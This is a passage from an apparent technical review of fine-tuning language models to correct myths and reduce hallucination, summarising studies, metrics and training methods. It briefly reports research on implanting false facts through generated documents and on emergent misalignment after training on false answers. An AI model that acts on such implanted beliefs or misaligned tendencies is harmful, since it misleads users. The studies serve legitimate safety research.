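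Even with the twins, training caused false alarms on other material. MACAW labelled 12.6% of ordinary science questions as tricky, and the quality of its answers to them dropped sharply. Hu and colleagues fixed much of this with replay, mixing general questions into the training data. False alarms fell to 1.4%, while accuracy on the false-premise test barely changed, at 86.7%. Most of their false premises are absurdities that few people believe, so the study shows how to teach a model to object to false premises but provides less evidence about correcting misconceptions it has learned.

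Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, applied the same method to Qwen2.5 7B, using the loaded cancer questions from *Cancer-Myth*. That dataset has no reference answers for its questions without false premises, so they took all their true examples from the general science set that Hu and colleagues had used for replay. As a result, the false claims about cancer had no matching true claims in the training data.

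Before training, the model properly corrected 1% of the cancer questions with false premises and accepted every sound one. After training, it corrected 89% of the questions with false premises but rejected all of the sound ones, even when given source passages to consult. Presumably the model had learned to associate false premises with questions about cancer and not with questions about school science.

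This is the closest available evidence on what the vaccine mix might do, since both take their true and false examples from sources that look different. It doesn't prove that Raza and colleagues' models behaved the same way. But the 89% would look like a great success in any study that tested models only on loaded questions.

### Training a model to detect, correct and answer

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Misleading Queries to Accurate Answers*, split the task into three rounds of training, each starting from the model that the previous round produced:

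1. Detection. The model reads a question, with a background passage where the dataset has one, and learns to output YES if the question contains misleading information and NO otherwise.
2. Correction. The model learns to rewrite a misleading question so that its meaning matches the original, sound question.
3. Answering. The model learns to answer the corrected or original question.

The larger Qwen2.5 72B generated the data by inserting small errors into existing questions. One original question asked when DuPont developed a high-strength fibre (Kevlar, in 1965), and the altered version called it a low-strength fibre. The training set included an altered question only if it was more than 80% similar to the original, measured by character edits, and a model answered it wrongly more than half the time. The set had 4,000 original questions and their 4,000 altered versions.

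Li and colleagues also ran ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, which makes this a better-controlled study than most in the area. These are the scores on a yes-or-no test of spotting false answers, using altered questions:

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2% | 48.1% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.6% | 53.2% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 51.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
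| Qwen2.5 14B | 54.3% | 60.7% | 71.3% |

For Llama 3 8B, detection training accounted for 12.5 of the 17.3 points gained, learning to rewrite the question for 0.9, and learning to answer for 3.9. The smaller Llama gained most from the answering round, and rewriting again added less than a point. A developer who wants a simpler version could therefore probably drop the rewriting round.

Some of the gain may come from practice with the format, because the detection round trains the model to answer YES or NO, as the test requires. However, the method also raised Llama 3 8B's score from 64.9% to 70.0% on multiple-choice questions padded with distracting details, where ordinary fine-tuning made no improvement.

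The method has limited relevance to myths. The errors are altered details, such as "England football" in a question about the Super Bowl, and the main dataset supplies a passage that contains the truth. The model can find the error by comparing the question with the passage, whereas correcting a myth requires it to reject the answer it would otherwise give. On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 14B improved from 0.709 to 0.748 on the main measure, but that measure compares the wording of answers with reference answers and does not check whether the answers are true.

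### Choosing the corrections

Fact-checkers are the obvious source for myths because they supply claims that people really make, along with reviewed evidence. But they choose claims for their news value, and a model may already reject many of them, as Raza and colleagues' untrained models did with nearly half. Li and colleagues' error filter solves this by keeping only the questions a model usually gets wrong. It would be sensible to combine the two by taking claims from fact-checkers, sampling the model's answers to each, and training it on corrections of the claims it repeats. Each myth also needs to be paired with a similar question whose premise is true. For the loaded knuckle question, the pair could ask which exercises will slow the arthritis I'm getting from an old knuckle injury, since joint injuries can lead to arthritis.

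Corrections seem to teach models more when they explain the error than when they only deny the claim. Hu and colleagues asked their writers to do more than negate the premise, and report that with only 32 training pairs, models that also learned to explain the error classified questions much more accurately than models trained only to classify. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) studied the opposite process, training models to imitate students' mistakes in mathematics. The models failed to acquire the misconceptions without intermediate solution steps in the data, however many examples they saw. Correcting a myth may not work the same way.

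Explanations might also prevent the misalignment that can arise from fine-tuning a model on claims it disbelieves. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B on harmless but false answers. The more strongly the model disbelieved the answers, the more often it gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions, with the rate rising from 4% to over 60% in the mathematics experiments. For 12 individual facts, they also compared data that only asserted the false version with data that built a coherent story around it. The story led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and the model came to believe the false version more.

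Training on a true correction could conceivably also increase misalignment in a model that firmly believes the myth, since the correction looks false to that model. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test this. The model already believed all the true facts in their control data, and training on those facts caused no rise in misalignment. The possible risk is a reason to give the model evidence along with the verdict, and perhaps to check its behaviour on unrelated questions after training.

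Tests with direct questions understate the benefit of varied training documents. When Slocum and colleagues generated the same number of documents (40,000) from more varied prompts, answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the model became much better at applying the implanted fact to related problems. For the knuckle myth, varied texts might include advice for pianists, a rheumatology leaflet and a quiz, all written as if the true answer were common knowledge.

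The training set should also include tasks that contain myths. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises, first alone and then inside routine tasks. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of them alone and 10.0% inside a task. Qwen3.5-Plus did best, correcting 98.7% and 79.7%. Part of the drop came from models following instructions, because the tasks discouraged unsolicited commentary, but real users give such instructions too. A suitable training example would pair a request for a short leaflet warning pianists that knuckle cracking causes arthritis with a reply that points out the mistake and offers an accurate leaflet instead.

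The vaccine results support making corrected claims 5 to 10% of the fine-tuning data, though developers should measure that share in reply tokens as well as examples. The make-up of the rest probably matters just as much. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real user questions and found false premises in about 13, so questions with sound premises should heavily outnumber those with false ones. Many of the sound questions should also closely resemble the false-premise ones.

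Slocum and colleagues typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to implant one false fact, while Raza and colleagues gave their models one correction per claim, repeated three times. Those corrections probably brought out knowledge the models already had, or made them more likely to reject claims in general, rather than firmly installing 1,611 new beliefs. Correcting a misconception that a model states confidently, like the brain myth, may take hundreds or thousands of varied examples. If the correction is new to the model, learning it can also damage facts the model had right.

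## How training on new facts raises hallucination, and how to limit it

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it give wrong answers to questions it previously answered correctly. Research on this effect calls these errors "hallucinations". In the cleanest experiment, accuracy on well-known facts fell by about 15 points while the model learned 8,000 new ones, and adding a term to the training loss reduced the drop to about two points. Nearly all the evidence concerns plain facts about people, places and works. Training on corrections of myths may have different effects, especially when the model confidently gives the wrong answer.

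### The price of learning new facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 question-answer pairs. They varied the share of Unknown pairs (those the model never got right in SLiCK's tests) from none to all, and kept the set's size and mix of topics the same. No person or place from training appeared in the test, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it already knew.

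The model learned the Unknown pairs slowly. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when the model had learned most of the known pairs but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. At that point, models trained with and without the Unknown pairs did about equally well. With further training on a half-Unknown set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes, by which time the model could reproduce every training answer. Accuracy barely fell when the Unknown pairs were left out.

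A simple regression describes the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K is the number of Known pairs the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for Unknown pairs. The fit is close (R² = 0.86) and is the basis for the claim that hallucination rises linearly with U. Learning Unknown pairs that make up half the set should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which matches the drop from 43.0% to 38.8%.

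Overall accuracy hides how much the model lost, because a third of the test questions were Unknown to begin with. The losses on HighlyKnown questions, which the model had answered correctly under every prompt, are much larger:

| Training pairs | HighlyKnown questions right at the peak | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| MaybeKnown only | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown only | 95.6% | 55.8% |

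Accuracy also fell on seven types of question that the training data didn't contain, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 points on the types it did contain. Training a model on where towns are located can therefore weaken its answers about who founded a company.

### Three explanations and a test

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, such as the capital of a region or the language of a book, and tested it on HighlyKnown facts held out of training. Accuracy on these rose to 93% in the first pass or two, as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. When they trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended at 85 to 86% accuracy with the Unknown facts and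 95 to 97% without them.

Three mechanisms could explain why training on new facts raises hallucination. One is cloned behaviour, where training rewards an answer to every question, including those the model lacks the knowledge to answer, so the model learns to guess. Another is limited capacity, where new facts displace old ones because the network can't store both. The last is interference, where a new fact damages old facts that the network represents in a similar way.

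To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question, the range of answers and the training were the same for both. Cloned behaviour, as they define it, should do equal harm with both kinds of name, while limited capacity should do more harm as the number of facts grows, whatever the places are called.

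The model learned all the invented facts in every condition. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented facts were about a million places with realistic names, but by no more than 4 when they were about a million identifiers. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random codes made almost no difference, so the loss of accuracy depended on the subject of the fact and not on its answer.

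Kaplan and colleagues then made some of the names less name-like by replacing one or two of their tokens with random ones. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities. The loss after training on 10,000 facts followed the same order:

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on real places |
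|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two random tokens | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one random token | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Names built from real ones | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence against a simple capacity limit, since the model stored a million identifier facts with little harm. It is weaker evidence against cloned behaviour, because identifiers look nothing like real place names. A model could learn to guess whenever it sees an identifier and still answer questions about Milan as before. A guessing habit that spreads to similar-looking questions would produce much the same results as interference.

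Cloned behaviour may still explain how a model responds to questions it could never answer. Gekhman and colleagues summarise *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) as finding that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers its training data gave to unfamiliar questions. It makes up a confident fact if those answers were confident facts, and should tend to say "I don't know" if they said that. Interference can therefore destroy old knowledge while cloned behaviour encourages the model to make up answers where it had no knowledge.

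### Why similar subjects interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the network as an associative memory. Each subject x has a key, k_x, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each answer y has a direction, u_y. The memory W is the sum, over all stored facts, of the answer's direction times the subject's key:

W = Σ u_answer k_subjectᵀ

To answer a question about x, the model scores each possible answer y as s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x and returns the answer with the highest score. A model that has learned that Milan is in Italy gives Italy the highest score for Milan.

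Now train the model on the invented fact that Bergadena is in Greece. One training step changes the memory by

ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ,

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them before the step. The same step also changes the score of Greece as an answer for Milan:

change = η × ⟨u_Greece, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

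The angle brackets measure how far two lists of numbers point the same way. The change is the learning rate, times the strength of the push towards Greece, times the similarity between the keys for Bergadena and Milan. Because these keys are similar, some of the push reaches Milan. Loc_fcfb46ee gets an equally strong push, but less of it reaches Milan because its key is less similar to Milan's. If enough such pushes lift Greece above Italy, the model no longer gives Italy as Milan's country.

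For many new facts at once, the approximate chance of forgetting an old one is

Pr(forget) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) ),

where g is a decreasing function, m is the lead that the right answer had over its closest rival, S is the sum of the squared similarities between the old subject and all the new ones, and d is the length of the keys. More new facts, or more similar ones, raise S and make forgetting more likely. A large lead protects a fact.

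Their results on MaybeKnown facts, which the model gave under some prompts but not others, also fit the role of the lead. Accuracy on these facts fell from about 64% to 43% in the small model, a bigger loss than on HighlyKnown facts. A model that sometimes gives the truth about knuckle cracking and sometimes the myth has only a narrow lead for the truth, so training on unrelated new facts could make it favor the myth again.

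The formula predicts which facts are most at risk but not how many a model will lose. The random identifiers did little damage even though they had a non-negligible similarity of 0.45 to real cities. The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during training and that every new fact has a different answer, but in the experiments the keys drifted and the same countries appeared repeatedly as answers.

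### Where the damage happens

Two more studies used invented biographies to control exactly which facts a model learned. They reached different conclusions about which part of the network fails. A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between words, with feed-forward layers, which seem to store much of the factual knowledge.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch, with 44 million parameters by default. As soon as a model began to learn about individual people, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people it had never seen. Fine-tuning on new people then erased much of what it knew about the old ones within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning,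 and a network with no attention layers lost old knowledge in the same way on a toy memory task. Zucchet and colleagues therefore conclude that the training corrupts the feed-forward memories.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, instead link these hallucinations to changes in attention. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the birth year, death year, university and degree subject of 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about these facts. When they replaced the questions about one attribute with questions about people new to the model, accuracy on that attribute fell by at least half, from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years. The model also paid less attention to the person's name while answering, and it made more errors when this attention fell further.

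The evidence for feed-forward layers seems stronger. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. Training only the attention layers caused little forgetting, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. Dang and colleagues showed that penalizing changes to the attention layers' outputs reduced the damage. But those outputs also depend on the feed-forward layers below them, so the penalty limited changes to both kinds of layer. On one test set of real facts, the penalty reduced errors even though attention to the names fell further.

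Dang and colleagues also found that a small number of new facts did much more damage when they were the only examples of their kind in the training set. When known facts of the same kind stayed in the set, accuracy declined slowly until new facts dominated.

The damage also spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with the same meaning. In a test with reasoning questions, training on new facts lowered accuracy by 25.6% on the trained task, by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. A correction set that uses a single template could therefore harm any true answer that shares the template.

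### Unfamiliar claims in longer answers

Real fine-tuning data rarely consists of one-line facts. A reply of several paragraphs can mix claims the model knows with claims it doesn't, and training on a more accurate reply can make the model hallucinate more.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) showed this with biographies written by Llama 2 7B. Wikipedia supported 39.1% of the claims the model made unaided and 55.4% of those it made with retrieved documents, as measured by an automatic metric called FActScore. A copy of the model fine-tuned on its unaided biographies then scored 37.9%, while a copy fine-tuned on the better ones written with documents scored 35.7%. The gap is small and the test covered only 183 people, but the more accurate training data clearly didn't help.

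Preference training widened the gap considerably. When the preferred biographies came from the model with access to documents and the rejected ones from the model alone, the score dropped to 23.5%, with 34.9 wrong claims per biography. When both came from the model alone and FActScore was used to pick the better one, the score was 41.6%, with 20.7 wrong claims per biography.

*FLAME* therefore trains the model on its own answers for instructions that call for facts, and on human-written answers for everything else, such as stories. Together with preference pairs ranked for accuracy, this raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter model by 5.6 points over ordinary training, without making it worse at following instructions.

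The supervised half of the method may not carry over to newer models. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried it on Qwen 3 4B and found no gain: 34.0% of claims in biographies were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. One reason they give is that a model's own answers contain misconceptions it has learned. If those answers include the myth that we use 10% of our brains, training on them reinforces it.

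### Keeping new facts out

The simplest remedies stop the model from learning unfamiliar facts at all. Early stopping ends training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks. It adds no training, and it prevented a 4.2-point loss of accuracy on Gekhman and colleagues' half-Unknown set. It is harder to use when the data covers many tasks that peak at different times. It might also fail when old knowledge collapses at the very start of training, as it did in Zucchet and colleagues' case.

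Dropping the Unknown items avoids the problem of when to stop training, but someone has to test the model on every item first, and the model is never trained on the facts it lacks. Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabelling these items "I don't know", which removed most of the late decline as well. Between the peak and 50 passes, accuracy on the questions the model answered didn't change, and the share it answered fell by only about 3 percentage points.

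For long replies, Becker and colleagues developed a finer filter called Recall Rewrite. It works on one claim at a time:

1. A stronger model splits a training reply into atomic claims and writes five questions about each claim that depends on knowledge.
2. The model that is about to undergo training answers each question twice.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
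4. The stronger model rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

On 3,468 conversations, about 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims passed. These are the results for Qwen 3 4B, on biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 varied subjects:

| Test | Training | Claims with support | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
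| Biographies | Ordinary | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Biographies | Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |
| Varied subjects | Ordinary | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 |
| Varied subjects | Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 |

The model became more accurate largely by saying less. It refused to write half of the biographies, almost always those of people the ordinary model made things up about, but it also refused some well-known subjects in the other test. The filter also takes a lot of computation, because the model must answer ten times for every claim and a stronger model must judge each answer.

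Another experiment suggests that even a moderate share of unfamiliar claims removes the benefit. Becker and colleagues built training sets with the same prompts and the same number of refusals, and varied only which knowledge-dependent claims they kept. After training on known claims alone, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies had support, compared with 39.5% after training on equal numbers of known and unknown claims and 39.1% after training on unknown claims alone. The model refused 214, 13 and 4 times respectively, although each set contained 302 refusals. Kang and colleagues' finding would explain this. In the first set, refusals are the only responses to unfamiliar material, so the model learns to refuse, whereas the other sets also contain unfamiliar claims stated as fact.

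None of this did much to reduce misconceptions. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, Recall Rewrite scored 55.5% and ordinary fine-tuning 54.4%. A gain this small is roughly what one would expect from a method that removes claims the model doesn't know and adds no corrections.

### Letting new facts in

Kaplan and colleagues wanted the model to learn the new facts and keep the old ones. Their method, self-distillation, adds a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model:

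loss = next-token loss + λ × τ² × KL(teacher ‖ student)

The student is the model in training. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student, saved after one pass over known facts, when the student has learned the question format but no new facts. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and τ is a temperature that sharpens or flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

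These results are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Training | Known facts kept out of training, right at the end | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Known facts only | 95.8% | None in training |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
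| Feed-forward layers only | 78.2% | 94.1% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Self-distillation reduced the drop from the 93% peak to about 2 points and lowered new learning by about one point. It was the only method in the comparison that did well on both measures. Penalties on weight changes did little better than ordinary training unless they were strong enough to stop the model from learning new facts, probably because limiting total weight change doesn't target the changes that move probability from Italy to Greece.

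A comparison within self-distillation supports this. Applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens did nothing. The method needs extra computation because the teacher must also process every training batch, and a strong penalty slows learning.

Training only the attention layers suits a developer who wants to teach a format or tone but no new facts. Kaplan and colleagues are inconsistent about how well this protects old facts. In one appendix, they report that training all the attention layers works as well as training a single component of those layers, but in another they say that only training the single component works. A developer should test this on their own model.

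Both methods also limited the loss of accuracy on known facts when the training data was ordinary instruction data. After five passes over 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies, accuracy was 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary training, 1.7 points below with self-distillation, and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. The factual test had only 229 questions, so the difference between the two methods is weak evidence that either is better. A judge model preferred the self-distilled model's replies about as often as the ordinary model's (52.3% and 50.5%), and the attention-only model's slightly less often (47.2%).

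A less demanding option is to save some known facts for the end of training. Dang and colleagues, who call this method KnownPatch, trained a model on new facts and then on a batch of known ones. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained on known facts alone, and it was much better than when they shuffled the same data. Even 5% helped. The method also worked for kinds of fact that the final batch didn't include, so the gain didn't come merely from relearning the facts in that batch.

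### What this means for corrections

Corrections of myths fall between facts the model already knows and facts that are new to it. Training on a correction should do little harm when the model already gives the true answer some of the time, as with knuckle cracking. Overwriting a myth the model states confidently, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains, may damage its knowledge of related facts. These predictions are inferred from studies of ordinary facts.

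The best evidence that training on known facts does little harm is the MaybeKnown training by Gekhman and colleagues, which lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown questions by less than a point even after 50 passes. But such training isn't always harmless. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) also trained only on MaybeKnown facts, then classified a large set of trivia questions again. In Qwen2 7B, 31% of WeaklyKnown facts moved up at least one class, but 21% of HighlyKnown facts moved down. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 43% and 14%. Some of this movement is chance, since facts also change class when researchers simply repeat the test, but Li and colleagues attribute a significant part to the training. To limit the loss, they mixed some HighlyKnown facts into the next round of training.

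Training only on well-known facts also did harm in Kaplan and colleagues' small model, cutting accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 15% to between 4 and 5%. If the truth about a myth is one of these rarely given answers, a training set full of easy facts could make the model even less likely to give it. The training set therefore needs to include the corrections, even when the model already half knows them.

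There is less evidence about correcting myths that a model holds confidently. Gekhman and colleagues excluded altered versions of facts the model already knew, because these would update its knowledge rather than add to it. The vaccine experiment by Raza and colleagues barely lowered scores on a broad academic test. However, many of its corrections probably didn't have to overwrite a confident belief, and such a test could easily miss damage to a few related facts.

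The closest evidence comes from knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a trained model. According to Kaplan and colleagues, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) found that an edit rearranges the model's representations around the edited subject and displaces its unedited neighbours.

The memory formula gives a reason to expect the same from corrections. When a model is nearly certain of the myth, ū is almost identical to the myth's own direction, so each training step moves the output towards the truth and directly away from the myth. Training has to continue until the truth scores higher than the myth, which starts far ahead, and each step also partly shifts the output for every subject with a similar key. Correcting the brain myth might therefore weaken true answers to other questions about the brain, particularly any whose answer really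 is 10%. However, the largest losses in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments came with a million new subjects, and a list of myths is short, so correcting 50 of them should do local damage at most.

Most of these remedies don't suit training on corrected claims. Early stopping ends training before the model has learned the correction. Filtering out Unknown items removes the correction from the training data, and Recall Rewrite would remove it too, because a model that has learned the misconception contradicts the correction in nearly every answer. With attention-only training, the model learned almost no new facts, though the method might suit corrections the model has already partly learned.

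Self-distillation allows a model to learn new facts, but when the model has already learned a myth, the teacher gives that myth a high probability. Suppose the teacher gives the myth 95% and the truth 5%. With λ and the temperature τ both set to 1, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are the average of the teacher's and the target's, so the student would give the truth 52.5% and the myth 47.5%. With Kaplan and colleagues' temperature of 0.5, the truth would get about 63%. In both cases, the student's most likely answer would be right, but it would still repeat the myth in a third or more of its sampled answers. With an unfamiliar fact, the teacher's probability is spread over many wrong answers, so the truth easily becomes more likely than any of them.

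A developer could apply the penalty to all the training data except the tokens where the correction contradicts the myth. An experiment would need to test whether this still protects neighbouring facts. Dang and colleagues' findings are a further reason to vary the wording of the corrections and include true facts about the same subjects. They also suggest saving a batch of known facts for the end of training.

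## Ranking answers by factuality for preference training

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, preference training directly penalises a myth when it appears in the rejected answer of a pair. In the study that established the method, errors in short biographies fell by more than half and the number of correct claims rose. There is much less evidence on myths. In the main experiment that tested them, the model that scored the answers often ranked a persuasive falsehood above the truth.

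### From sampled answers to ranked pairs

Ranking answers by hand is slow. Professional fact-checkers in an earlier project needed about nine minutes for each model-written biography, and checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, automated the work:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt. Llama 1 7B wrote ten biographies of each person, at temperature 1.0 so that they would differ.
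2. Split each answer into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements. GPT-3.5 did this, so that a sentence about where and when Yo-Yo Ma was born became one claim about the place and one about the year.
3. Score each claim for truthfulness, and average the scores to get a score for the whole answer.
4. Compare every two answers to the same prompt. The answer with the higher score becomes the preferred one, and tied pairs drop out.
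5. Fine-tune the model on all the sampled answers, then train it on the pairs with DPO.

Ten biographies per person make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so the training set of 296 people had 13,320 pairs, minus ties. The medical set had six answers to each of six questions about 150 conditions, which make up to 13,500 pairs. These totals overstate how much information the training data holds, since all 13,320 biography pairs come from 2,960 biographies. The tests used 59 other people and 50 other conditions.

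### How DPO learns from one pair

For each pair, DPO computes this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability under the frozen starting model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely training holds the model to its starting point.

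In the question about cracking your knuckles, with β = 0.1, the two models are identical before training, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of "Nothing in particular happens" and halves the probability of "You may develop arthritis", the number inside σ becomes 0.1 × 0.693 + 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

In principle, this loss can overturn a myth that the model strongly favors. If the model initially gives the myth a 95% probability and the truth 5%, the two become equally likely once the odds shift by a factor of 19. At that point the loss is 0.557, and training on the pair still pushes the model about 85% as hard as it did at the start.

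The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it would also be 0.626 if the probability of the truthful answer halved and that of the myth fell to an eighth of its original value. The lost probability would go to other answers, which could also be false. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model gives truthful answers more often, and a developer should sample answers during training to check.

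### Two ways to score a claim

Tian and colleagues compared two scorers. The reference-based one is FActScore, which *FLAME* also used. A small model fine-tuned for fact-checking decides whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports each claim, and the answer's score is the fraction of claims that the article supports.

The other scorer uses only the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, Llama 1 7B answers it 20 times, and software groups equivalent answers. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. The question's wording matters because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could split the answers between the cello and basketball, which would look like doubt about his instrument.

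This scorer never checks whether the claim belongs to the largest group. If a biography says Yo-Yo Ma was born in Vienna and 18 of the 20 answers say Paris, the false claim still scores 0.9. An answer can therefore score well by covering subjects on which the model is consistent, even if its claims about them are false. The claims that we use 10% of our brains and that we use all of them would probably lead to the same question and get the same score, which is one reason confidence rewards can't be relied on to remove myths.

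### Results for biographies and medical questions

These are the average numbers of correct and incorrect claims per answer. The supervised column shows the model after fine-tuning on the sampled answers, before any ranking.

| Model and task | Supervised only | Ranked by Wikipedia | Ranked by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.78 correct, 12.16 incorrect | 14.81 correct, 3.75 incorrect | 10.59 correct, 2.94 incorrect |
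| Llama 2, biographies | 12.19 correct, 5.19 incorrect | 17.06 correct, 2.00 incorrect | 11.31 correct, 2.06 incorrect |
| Llama 1, medical | 10.75 correct, 6.31 incorrect | 10.88 correct, 4.50 incorrect | 12.31 correct, 6.88 incorrect |
| Llama 2, medical | 11.75 correct, 6.75 incorrect | 12.53 correct, 3.47 incorrect | 11.41 correct, 4.80 incorrect |

Ranking answers by Wikipedia reduced errors and added correct claims in all four cases. Ranking by confidence removed about as many errors from biographies, but the models also made fewer correct claims. It did worse on medical questions, where Llama 1 made more errors than before. Llama 1 also made more correct claims, and the share of its claims that were correct rose from 63.0% to 64.2%.

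Human checkers also found gains, so FActScore alone doesn't explain them. Tian and colleagues paid people to check Llama 1's answers, and by their count the share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. But the checkers used the same Wikipedia articles as FActScore, so they would have missed any error in those articles.

The gains were smaller for a model that had already gone through post-training, which is the kind developers usually work with. For Llama 2 Chat, preference training on answers ranked against Wikipedia lowered errors from 6.41 to 4.06 per biography, but only from 5.50 to 5.25 per medical answer.

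Neither task was built to test misconceptions. A question about the common symptoms of a stroke isn't especially likely to elicit a popular myth, and most errors in biographies are probably fabrications. In one example, the supervised model wrote that the Indian businessman Mukesh Ambani was born in Mumbai, while the models trained with each kind of ranking gave the correct birthplace, Aden in Yemen. This looks more like replacing a plausible guess with a fact the model had already learned than removing a widespread false belief.

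### Learning from sentences instead of whole answers

Averaging over claims can reinforce a myth. Suppose one answer makes eleven true claims and repeats the knuckle myth, so it scores 92%. Another corrects the myth but gets two dates wrong out of twelve claims, so it scores 83%. The answer with the myth is preferred, and DPO raises the probability of all its sentences, including the false one.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, address this by labelling each sentence true or false and leaving some of them out of the loss:

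loss = −log σ( β M_w − β M_l )

M_w sums log [π / π_ref] over only the true sentences of the preferred answer, and M_l does the same over only the false sentences of the rejected answer. In the knuckle example, M_w no longer includes the sentence with the myth, so training neither reinforces nor penalises it. Training penalises the myth only when it appears in a rejected answer.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions covering 2,682 topics. They tested it on 177 questions about other topics, which they call in-domain, and on 183 out-of-domain biographies. They scored the in-domain answers with FActScore and with ANAH-v2, which had also labelled the training sentences.

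| Model | In-domain, ANAH-v2 | In-domain, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% |
| Trained with Tian and colleagues' method | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% |
| Plain DPO with ANAH-v2 labels | 68.4% | 23.4% | Not reported |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 53.4% | 21.9% | 40.5% |

The jump from 49% to 78% is less impressive than it looks, because the same system labelled the training data and marked the test. Measured by FActScore on the same questions, the gain is 6 points, and the benefit of masking over plain DPO is about 2 points instead of 9. On biographies, Mask-DPO did only slightly better than the older method.

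Covering more topics helped more than asking more questions about each one. With a third of the data, the model scored 69.0% after training on one question about each of the 2,682 topics, and 65.0% after training on three questions about each of 894. For a fixed number of questions, covering many myths briefly is probably better than covering a few in depth.

### Where the truthful answer comes from

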